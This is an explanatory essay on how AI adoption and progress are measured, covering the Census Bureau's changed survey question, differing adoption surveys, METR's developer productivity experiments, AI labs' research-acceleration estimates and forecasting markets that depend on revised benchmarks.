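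An overlap period would have measured the effect directly. With about 20,000 responses every two weeks, splitting one panel between the two questions would have measured the difference to within about 1 point, and doing so for a full 12-week cycle to within about 0.4. (Both figures assume simple random sampling. The survey's weights would widen them somewhat.)

An overlap would also have given separate results for each kind of business. Allen finds that the jump between the two series was 47% in professional services, where reported use rose by 10.6 points to about 33%. In manufacturing it was 159%, from about 5% to 12%. A law firm that drafts contracts with AI is using it to produce a service, whereas a manufacturer may use it only in the office. The break was also larger for big companies. Willison (2026) writes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that reported use at firms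 with at least 250 employees rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% by early 2026. Multiplying every old figure by 1.65 would therefore give wrong results for most sectors and firm sizes, even if it worked for the country as a whole.

European data proved a poor substitute for an overlap between the old and new American questions. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) used a European survey that records both AI use in production and AI use for any purpose, which is on average five times as common. Applying the European relationship to the American production figures gave estimates of 34% for early 2025 and 45% for October 2025, while the new American question gave 17%. One likely reason for the gap is that the European survey lists eight specific technologies, which may remind firms of uses they would otherwise forget.

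Another possible reason is that American businesses read the old question loosely. If 10.5% used AI in production and 17.3% used it for anything, about 61% of AI users used it in production. In the European Union, the share is about 21%. When the Bureau asked about 15 separate functions in its supplement, production was one of the least common uses of AI. Many American businesses probably counted marketing or office work as part of "producing services", while others left it out.

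### Was adoption already speeding up?

Growth in AI use was accelerating before the question's wording changed. Use rose by about 2 percentage points from September 2023 to September 2024 and by 3.9 points over the following year. The acceleration is much smaller in relative terms, with growth of about 55% in the first year and 68% in the second.

In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two joined lines to the old series alone. The slope rises from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around 25 August 2024. Poleg calls the result exploratory because the program searched for the best break date and successive surveys aren't independent. Over the slower period, use rose by 1.7 points in the first five months, then barely moved until September 2024.

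Businesses' forecasts support the same conclusion. The Bureau also asks whether a business expects to use AI in the next six months. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organization, notes that the share answering yes began to climb in August 2024, while current use stayed on its earlier trend. Current use began to grow faster about six months later, at the start of 2025.

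Growth then slowed in the second quarter of 2025, according to Allen. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* weighted the old figures by employment and estimated that the share had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp drop among the largest firms. The drop may have been noise or a real pause. No later data can settle which, because the Bureau then stopped asking the old question.

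The two series don't show whether growth sped up or slowed down across the break. The new series rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in 46 weeks, a pace of 8.3 points or 49% a year. If the new question would always have found 1.65 times as many users as the old one, growth slowed from 68% a year to 49%. But if it would always have found 6.8 points more, use on the new definition grew by 31% in the year to September 2025, from 12.5% to 16.4%, and growth has since sped up. Asking both questions for a year or so could have shown which assumption is closer to the truth, because a single survey measures the gap at only one level of use.

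Comparisons within the new series are safer because businesses answered the same question throughout. In three-survey averages, use grew at about 6 percentage points a year from late November 2025 to early May 2026, and at nearly 11 points a year from then until late September. The faster growth since May therefore doesn't come from a change in wording.

### Was it worth losing the trend?

A Census economist who had worked on the survey opposed the change. The economist told Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at the financial technology company Ramp, that it meant starting again and losing the ability to track growth in AI use since 2023.

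Kharazian supports the change. He finds the old wording confusing because it's unclear how a software company should answer a question about producing goods. The old question also missed much of the work that AI is changing, such as finance, sales and customer service. Some critics say the wider question picks up weaker uses. He replies that a massive share of American work happens in the back office.

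The interviews strongly support the new wording. Some respondents took the old question to cover hiring and accounting and others didn't, so it was a poor measure of either production use or business use in general. It could still have revealed a trend if people had misread it the same way every year, but that was becoming less likely as chatbots spread to ordinary office work. The drawback of the new wording is that a firm that answers yes may only be drafting emails, whereas Bonney and colleagues had argued in 2024 that significant use was the kind worth tracking.

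The old series is still good evidence that AI use grew between 2023 and 2025, so Kharazian overstates the loss in writing that changing a question makes the earlier data essentially worthless. The Census economist's objection applies better to how the Bureau made the change. The Bureau could have linked the levels of the two series, without lengthening anyone's questionnaire, by giving some panels the old question and others the new one for one 12-week cycle.

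### "Super Intelligence"

The Bureau changed the wording of the new series after less than a year, although the definition stayed the same. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order applies the new name to the same technologies as the legal definition of AI. From 19 October, the Bureau asked businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", and explained in brackets that this was formerly called AI.

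The share answering yes barely changed, from 24.6% to 24.2%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% and stresses that nobody has established the cause. With about 20,000 responses per survey, chance alone would rarely move the "do not know" share by more than a percentage point. That share had been 10–11% in late 2025, so the new name is the most likely explanation.

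The direction of the change in AI use depends on how analysts treat these uncertain answers. The Bureau counts them in the total, but if they are left out, the share answering yes rises from 27.2% to 28.1%. The Bureau's researchers excluded "do not know" answers when they studied the Annual Business Survey but kept them in the newer survey. To compare the two, Bonney and colleagues removed these answers from their February 2024 figure, which raised it from 5.4% to 6.0%, against 3.2% in 2019. Even then, the comparison probably understates growth, because the 2019 question covered three years and the later one only two weeks.

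### Why other surveys find more

Several estimates for about the same date are far above the Bureau's:

| Source | Date | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census business survey | December 2025 | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Census business survey, weighted by employment | November 2025–January 2026 | Workers whose firm uses AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI on the job | 41% |
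| Ramp | December 2025 | Businesses that pay for AI | 47% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | Workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | Workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

Weighting makes a large difference because, according to Allen, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but provide 56% of the jobs. In the autumn of 2026, about 41% of these large firms used AI, compared with 21–24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees. Counting each firm once gives an average of 23%, while weighting the same answers by each size group's share of jobs gives about 34%.

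Allen thinks differences in samples and units are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives the Bureau's own employment-weighted figure as 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%, so most of the gap must have other causes.

The surveys differ in who answers them. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends the Survey of Business Uncertainty to senior executives, who should know more about their firm's technology than a bookkeeper filling in a Census form. Executives may also feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI. Uncertain answers matter most in large firms. In the early Census data, firms that answered "do not know" had 49 employees on average, compared with 19 for firms that answered no. Counting all the uncertain firms as non-users therefore lowers the employment-weighted figure more than the figure that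 counts each firm equally.

The definition of AI also matters. In the executives' survey, asking about language models instead of any AI lowers the result by 24 points. The threshold for "using" AI can also be low. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, although the executives' own use averaged only an hour and a half a week.

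Surveys that recruit mainly among large or technically advanced companies can be even less accurate. In April 2023 the consulting firm McKinsey found that 55% of its respondents' organizations used AI, about 15 times the Bureau's first figure, from five months later. Bonney and colleagues note that technology, media and telecom companies made up about 15% of McKinsey's sample, while the information sector, which includes them, provides 2.6% of American jobs. Construction firms, which rarely use AI, seem to have been missing from the sample.

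Surveys of workers measure something different from surveys of businesses. In March 2026, about 19% of businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI. The Bureau also asked workers about AI that month in its Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey, according to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026). CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports that about 55% of workers said they used it on the job. Both figures can be correct, because workers are concentrated in large firms and some use AI without their employer having decided to adopt it. In the Bureau's supplement, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but workers used it for tasks at 23% of firms.

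The time window makes only a modest difference, except for daily use. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI at work at all, 35% had used it in the past week, and 12% had used it every day that week. The choice of months to compare can matter more. Mint used the same survey to argue that adoption was stalling, because daily use had risen only from 12.1% to 12.6% between August 2024 and August 2025. Allen's figures show daily use rising by 2.9 points, to 12%, between November 2024 and November 2025. The two sets of percentages may be based on slightly different groups of people, but daily use also seems to have dipped in the autumn of 2024, so growth looks larger when measured from November than from August.

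Ramp measures AI adoption by what businesses spend, so its figure doesn't depend on how people interpret a survey question. The figure leaves out free use, and Ramp says it probably undercounts companies that get Google's Gemini free with their office software. The sample is the businesses whose spending Ramp can see, which aren't a random selection, so the adoption rate can move simply because Ramp's mix of customers changes.

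The Census figure is the best of these for the share of American businesses that use AI, because its sample is large and representative. It does not measure the share of people who use AI at work. Comparing growth within one source is usually safer than comparing levels across sources, provided that the question and the sample have stayed the same.

### Weekly users, monthly users and users "in all"

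AI companies count users from their own records, so their totals don't depend on anyone's memory, but they choose what to count and when to announce it. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users "in all" in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

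The first figure is for ChatGPT, but the second may also include people who use only OpenAI's other products, such as its coding agent Codex. The second figure is up to 50% higher than the first, a year later. If 100 million people used only the other products, ChatGPT itself would have grown by about 38%. The earlier comparison, from 100 million users in 2023 to about eight times as many in October 2025, is sounder because both figures count weekly users of ChatGPT.

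Google reports monthly users. Its Gemini app passed 1 billion in October 2026, up from 650 million a year before, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). That is growth of about 54%, as long as Google hasn't changed what it counts as a user.

A monthly count is always at least as high as a weekly one, because anyone who used a service this week also used it this month. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 400 million people use a service every week and another 400 million use it one week in four. The service then has 500 million weekly users and 800 million monthly ones. A company that switched from weekly to monthly reporting would appear to grow by 60% with no change in use. Many published counts don't state the period they cover. Bonney and colleagues, for example, cite reports that ChatGPT had 180.5 million "users" in March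 2024. A reader who compares that figure with the 100 million weekly users of 2023 could easily mistake a change in the counting period for growth.

OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and Google reports 1 billion monthly users for the Gemini app. OpenAI's monthly total must be at least 1.2 billion, so if both companies count people in the same way, OpenAI has more users across its products than the Gemini app does, though the size of the lead is unknown. If Google had reported 1.3 billion monthly users, the figures couldn't have shown which company was ahead. They are also a poor basis for comparing the companies as a whole, since many people use Google's AI in its search engine or office software rather than in the app. Adding the two totals would double-count everyone who uses both services.

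### A usage index that added business customers

Some companies also publish data on what people do with AI. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by task and by how the user works with the model. The first edition, in February 2025, covered about a million conversations in Anthropic's chat app. It classed 43% of them as automation, in which the user hands over a task, and the rest as augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on the task together.

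In the September 2025 edition, automation in the app had risen to 49%, up 6 points since February. That edition also included businesses that connect their own software to Claude, and 77% of their use was automation. Anthropic reported the two groups separately, so readers can still compare the app's figures across editions. Pooling the groups in equal parts would give 63%, an apparent rise of 20 points since February, but 14 of those points would come from adding the business customers.

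## AI's effect on the speed of work: losing the comparison group

Adoption figures only count the people and firms that use AI. To measure how much faster AI makes them, researchers have to compare work done with AI to the same kind of work done without it. METR ran a randomized experiment of this kind in early 2025 and found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. When it ran a second experiment later that year, so many programmers objected to working without AI that METR no longer trusted the results.

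A before-and-after comparison is a poor way to measure AI's effect on speed, because a team that adopts AI also gains experience, hires people and moves on to other projects. Comparing users with non-users in the same month isn't much better, since the two groups probably differed before the users adopted AI. Randomly assigning which work is done with AI deals with both problems, but it requires people who are willing to work without AI when assigned to.

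### A coin flip for each task

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe METR's first experiment. They recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and contribute to, and paid them $150 an hour. On average the developers had worked on their projects for five years. Each listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long every task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. If it was, developers could use any tool or none, and most chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was

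change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

On this measure −50% means that AI halves the time a task takes.

The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the forecasts made before the coin flip.

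The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Their forecasts of how long each task would take were reasonably good, with a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so their main mistake was in judging how AI affected their speed. Outside experts did worse, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

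Tasks took 19% longer with AI in METR's study, but counting lines of code would have suggested that AI sped developers up. Developers with AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had forecast a task would take. Adjusted for the longer task times, that is roughly 24% more lines per hour worked. METR avoided this error by fixing the tasks in advance and timing them.

Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to all programming. They found evidence that the size of the projects and the developers' deep knowledge of them contributed to the slowdown, so AI might well help on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

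### Fewer people willing to work without AI

METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reported in a February update that ten of the original developers had returned and 47 new ones had joined. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects.

| Experiment | Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
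| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates are only weak evidence that the returning developers went from losing time to saving it. Both of the later intervals include zero, and the +19% covers all 16 original developers, six of whom didn't return. METR has published both datasets, so readers can calculate the early result for the ten who did. The new recruits' smaller estimated gain is slightly puzzling, because more of them worked on small or young projects, where the first study had suggested that AI might help more. The intervals are so wide that this difference may be due to chance.

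The bigger problem is that some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much that way. Another said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

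METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may explain some of the reluctance, but METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task once they knew they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This is a separate source of bias because it arises after tasks are randomly assigned. If developers mostly abandon the long tasks, the completed no-AI tasks will be unusually quick ones, and AI will look less useful than it is. Timing also became harder, because a developer who starts an agent on one task and works on something else while waiting has no obvious number of hours to record.

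METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, and that its estimates were probably a lower bound. It called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a slightly stronger claim, describing the same data as a sign of "material acceleration". That claim holds only if selection skewed the estimates in the direction METR's interviews suggest, which the experiment did not test.

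### How the estimate can fall while the effect grows

In an invented example, developers have 100 tasks a year, each taking two hours without AI. Half are ordinary tasks and half are well suited to AI. In the first year the developers submit all 100. By the second year AI has improved at both kinds, and the developers withhold 40 of the 50 well-suited tasks.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on ordinary tasks | 4% | 6% |
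| Time saved on suited tasks | 36% | 60% |
| True saving over all 100 tasks | 20% | 33% |
| Suited tasks submitted | 50 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Saving the experiment finds | 20% | 15% |

The last figure is (50 × 6 + 10 × 60) / 60 = 15%. The coin flips worked perfectly, and 15% is correct for the 60 tasks in the experiment. The result reflects a composition effect, which a larger sample wouldn't remove.

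If the researchers knew how many tasks suited to AI were missing, they could give the ten that remain five times the weight and recover the 33%. They would also have to assume that the ten resemble the other 40, which is doubtful when developers hold back the tasks on which they expect AI to help most. METR knows roughly what share of its developers withheld tasks, but can't work out the number of missing tasks from that.

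*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) used METR's data to estimate the size of the bias. The speed-up was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest, which fits METR's account of what the data was missing. Adding estimates for the missing developers and tasks raised the overall speed-up to about 20%, but the analyst deliberately chose assumptions that favored a large speed-up and didn't offer 20% as a best guess.

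METR said that it was changing the study's design and listed several options. It could run short, intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade developers to accept working without AI. Researchers could assign the tasks themselves so that developers can't hold any back, but the work would be less realistic. They could also randomly assign AI access once per developer instead of once per task. That would reduce the selection of tasks, but developers would risk losing AI for the whole study, so even more enthusiasts would stay away. METR also plans to use questionnaires and records of how developers use agents.

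Surveys need no comparison group because respondents estimate how they would have worked without AI, but the first experiment showed that such estimates can be badly wrong. Surveys can still measure speed and value separately. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made them about three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Both estimates could be right, because a developer who uses AI to finish a 20-hour task in two hours has worked ten times as fast but may never have thought the task worth 20 hours.

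### Anthropic compared with its own past

No AI company runs a second laboratory without AI, so estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research usually compare a company with its own past. METR did this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

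The public evidence for this is mostly Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the assessment that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The later period is the last year, which leaves METR less room to choose a favorable start date than if it had searched for the point where growth changed most. The earlier period matters just as much, because its growth rate is the denominator. METR lists an unusually low rate in 2023–2025 as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. If Anthropic's normal rate was a quarter higher than the measured one, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.5.

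Such a ratio can change considerably with the choice of baseline, as OpenAI's figures show. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the index. That is 1.2 times Epoch's rate for reasoning models, twice its rate for the period before April 2024, and 2.7 times its rate for non-reasoning models. Points on OpenAI's version may differ somewhat from Epoch's, but hardly enough to matter here.

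METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, counts of code, staff surveys and spending on agents. It also interviewed about 15 people. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the unreleased models included three that finished training between July and October 2026 and one from 2022. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

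Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and the redactions to the report, which is about 100 pages long, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That may be a good reason, but without those details nobody else can recompute the 1.9 with another reference period, or find out later how much a revision changed it.

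Measures closer to daily work give much larger numbers. In informal polls, staff using the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. People who have used AI every day for a year or more also have little recent experience of working without it.

Anthropic's count of code also has a baseline problem. Its engineers produced eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Claude already existed for nearly two years of that earlier period. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If AI lengthened code as much as it did in METR's first experiment, adjusting for that would reduce the increase to about 5.4 times. Kwa (2026), a METR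 researcher, calculated that eight times the code implies more than twice the research output per person under standard economic models. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his modeling.

### When is progress "twice as fast"?

These baselines matter because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing model risks, contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests had started to saturate. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, which also read a private version,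 said the public report understated the acceleration. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's August statement compares research with a world without AI, whereas METR's doubling is relative to an earlier period. These baselines can give different answers. Suppose the pace of research has risen from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without the additional help from AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes research 1.67 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. But Anthropic's researchers were already using AI in the earlier period. If it made them a fifth faster then, the pace without any AI would have been 0.83. Other improvements would since have raised that by a fifth, to 1.0, so AI now makes research twice as fast.

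In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The choice of historical baseline is therefore less urgent for the company, but outsiders now have a forecast to check instead of a measurement.

### The tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand over

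OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed as the models improved. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. If agents did only these two kinds of work and never got better at either, increasing monitoring from none of their work to 39% of it would raise their overall success rate from 25% to 46%. A shift that large in seven months is hard to believe, but an increase in monitoring's share from 20% to 35% would still add 8 points to the overall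 success rate.

The bias could also run the other way if researchers who trust their agents more give them harder problems, which would hide some of the improvement. Task length is an estimate too, and it gets harder to make as fewer people do such tasks by hand.

OpenAI's two reports also count success differently. According to Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September report had needed at least one human intervention, while the November figures count only tasks that agents completed on their own. If the same share of successes still needed help in October, the 35% for unaided work would be more than 70% with assisted successes included. The Rundown AI reports that the September charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 30 tasks in 100 succeed, 30 fail and 40 are unclear, the success rate is 30% with the unclear tasks included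 and 50% without them.

OpenAI also tried valuing agents without a comparison group. It asked research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output were proportional to headcount, a team with agents would produce about 1.7 times (1/0.6) as much as the same team without them. The true figure would be lower if the last people to join a team add less than the first. A separate question about computing power gave a median of 30%, which by the same reasoning implies about 1.4 times as much output. These answers are guesses about work without agents, like the developers' guesses in METR's first experiment.

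OpenAI could find out how much of the rise from 23% to 46% came from better agents by giving October's agents a random sample of March's tasks. It would need to have kept the code and data as they were in March, because many of those tasks have since been done.

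## Forecasts that depend on revised indicators

Forecasters depend on AI indicators in two ways. Some bet on questions that a published value will settle, such as the best score on an index at the end of the year. Others build models that project an indicator's level or growth rate forward. If the publisher revises the indicator, the question can get a different answer and the model can produce a different forecast, even though no AI system has changed.

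### Which value settles the question?

Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, has a market called *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* Traders choose between ranges mostly five points wide, and the judge uses the scores Epoch AI reports as of 31 December. If Epoch changes its method, rescales the index or updates the benchmarks, the latest official scores still count. But if the scores "change their meaning", the judge can adjust them to be comparable with those from when the question opened, or declare the outcome ambiguous.

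Epoch changed its method in November 2026 but kept the same scale, so the latest scores probably still count for the forecasting question. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 falls in the 170 to 175 range, but a score of exactly 175 belongs to the next range up. The November change moved strong models' scores by about 1 point on average, so another like it before the end of the year could change the winning range without any new model. Adjusting the scores to match the version in use when the question opened would be difficult, because Fable 5.2 has no score on that version. Someone would have to refit it with the new model's results, or guess.

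The rules of Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* let the judge settle each threshold as soon as a model passes it, which in effect makes the first published value final. Traders get their winnings early, but later corrections don't change the result. METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 14.5 hours, was above the question's 12-hour and 14-hour thresholds, but the March correction lowered it to just below both. If the judge had settled both thresholds in February, those results would have been wrong until May, when Claude Mythos Preview passed both.

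A third option is to use the value displayed at a fixed time. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) uses the scores on one dashboard at about 5 p.m. Eastern Time that day. This leaves little room for dispute, but forecasters have to predict the publisher's revisions as well as the models' progress. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* counts models released by the end of February but uses the values METR reported on 30 April, which left time for the March correction. Its ranges are also wide enough that Opus 4.6 stayed between 8 and 16 hours after the correction.

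Judges can also void a question, which is fair to both sides of a bet but doesn't show who forecast well. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* allows this if METR stops publishing a headline result and its new tests are too different to compare with those of mid-2025. A trader quoted an informal poll of about a dozen METR staff, who on average gave about a 40% chance that a similar question for the end of 2026 would turn out ambiguous.

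The best compromise is probably for a forecasting question to name the version of the test and use the value shown on a set date some weeks after the period ends. The publisher then has time to fix mistakes, and forecasters know which changes count. The question still needs a judge in case the publisher withdraws that version.

### The same threshold, a different growth rate

A revision can also change what a question's thresholds mean. The August 2026 question lists the doubling time that each threshold implies, starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Five months after GPT-5's release, METR revised that horizon to 214 minutes. The last column repeats the calculation from the revised value:

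| Horizon by the end of August 2026 | Doubling time stated in the question | Doubling time from the revised value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 9 months | 17 months |
| 8 hours | 7 months | 11 months |
| 12 hours | 5.3 months | 7.3 months |
| 16 hours | 4.5 months | 5.9 months |
| 24 hours | 3.7 months | 4.6 months |

A trader who expected a doubling every seven months would have predicted about 8 hours from the old value and almost 13 from the new one.

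Questions about growth rates are even more fragile, because both ends of the comparison can move. Manifold's *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* asked whether growth would be that slow for at least four months before 2026. One trader thought the answer was already yes, having calculated a doubling time of 6.5 months between o3 and GPT-5. METR's values at the time, 94 and 138 minutes for models released 113 days apart, give 6.7 months. The January 2026 values, 121 and 214 minutes, give 4.5. (Another trader had objected that o3 was slightly above the trend, which made the growth after it look slow.)

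### A benchmark that changed during the year

OSWorld tests whether models can do simple tasks on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. The question on the prediction market Manifold, *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, was copied from a survey by the website AI Digest at a time when the best score was 24.5%. In July 2025 OSWorld's developers released an update, OSWorld-Verified, that changed most of the instructions and grading scripts. Epoch AI found that the developers had since changed another 10% of the instructions, and that about 10% of tasks rely on live websites.

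One trader argued that scores on the new version shouldn't count. The judge, Eli Lifland, agreed that the original test should settle the question as far as possible. He planned to ask the developers for a score on the original and, if that failed, to make his best guess or void the question. The question resolved to 70–80% after AI Digest reported 72.5%, apparently on the new version.

Nobody can say with confidence what that system would have scored on the original test. Traders had compared two models across the versions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 26–28% to about 36%, while that of OpenAI's computer-use model fell from 33–36% to about 31%. Because the scores moved in opposite directions, there is no simple conversion between versions, and 72.5% is close enough to 70% for the version to matter.

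The result also depended on which systems counted. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* first gave the outcome of the survey question as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. The two figures fall in different ranges on Manifold. The traders' discussion suggests that the higher figure includes software that combines a model with a search through several possible actions.

The same change of version affected the grading of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland. *Checking in on AI-2027* compared the scenario's OSWorld forecast with scores on the new version. After a reader pointed this out, the author added a correction. The author still maintained that the versions were interchangeable for practical purposes, but the results for the two models above suggest they were not.

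A newer Manifold question asks when a model will reach 95% on OSWorld-Verified. It becomes void if the developers "substantially" modify the test, which will be hard to judge if they keep editing a few tasks at a time.

Revisions can also make a threshold reachable. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* includes a bet that the top score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 will reach 80%, and its rules don't specify which version of the test counts. When the question opened, the best score was 18.8%. If the 19 problems that Epoch later corrected or removed had all been impossible to get right, no model could have scored above 62% on the original test. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected test, so someone who had spotted the errors and bet against 80% because of them would have lost.

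### When will the time horizon reach 167 hours?

Models that project an indicator forward have a similar problem. If growth is exponential, the time to reach a target is

days = doubling time × log₂(target / current level)

METR's January 2026 figures show how much a revision can change a forecast. The forecast here starts from Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, and its target is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

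| | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Days to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old level, old trend | 289 minutes | 165.3 days | 846 | March 2028 |
| New level, old trend | 320 minutes | 165.3 days | 821 | February 2028 |
| Old level, new trend | 289 minutes | 130.8 days | 669 | September 2027 |
| New level, new trend | 320 minutes | 130.8 days | 650 | September 2027 |

The forecast date moves 196 days earlier, although METR had tested no new model. Nearly all of the shift comes from the steeper trend that resulted from METR's change of tasks. The higher starting level accounts for only 19 to 25 days.

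Errors in an indicator's level affect such forecasts less than errors in its growth rate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's time horizons are too long because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. Correcting for this shortens the horizons but delays the forecast dates by no more than about a year.

The interval around the new doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives a range of 532 to 800 days. The revision therefore moved the date by less than the width of that range. A forecaster who had published only "March 2028" would have seemed to change their mind dramatically, whereas a published range would have partly overlapped with the revised one.

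Later models have surpassed the horizons used here, so neither date is a current forecast. Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. If we start from its first published horizon of 14.5 hours and keep the new trend, the forecast reaches 167 hours in May 2027, about four months earlier than before. That shift comes from the release of a new model. METR later corrected the 14.5-hour figure, but the original is right for this comparison because METR had calculated the 320-minute figure without the correction too. By November 2026, METR estimated, using new tasks, that recent models had horizons of about a week of human work.

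In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR describes such a shift. She made her forecasts when Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month later, her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

### Updating a published model

The AI Futures Project publishes a model that forecasts when AI companies will have an Automated Coder, which the project defines as an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

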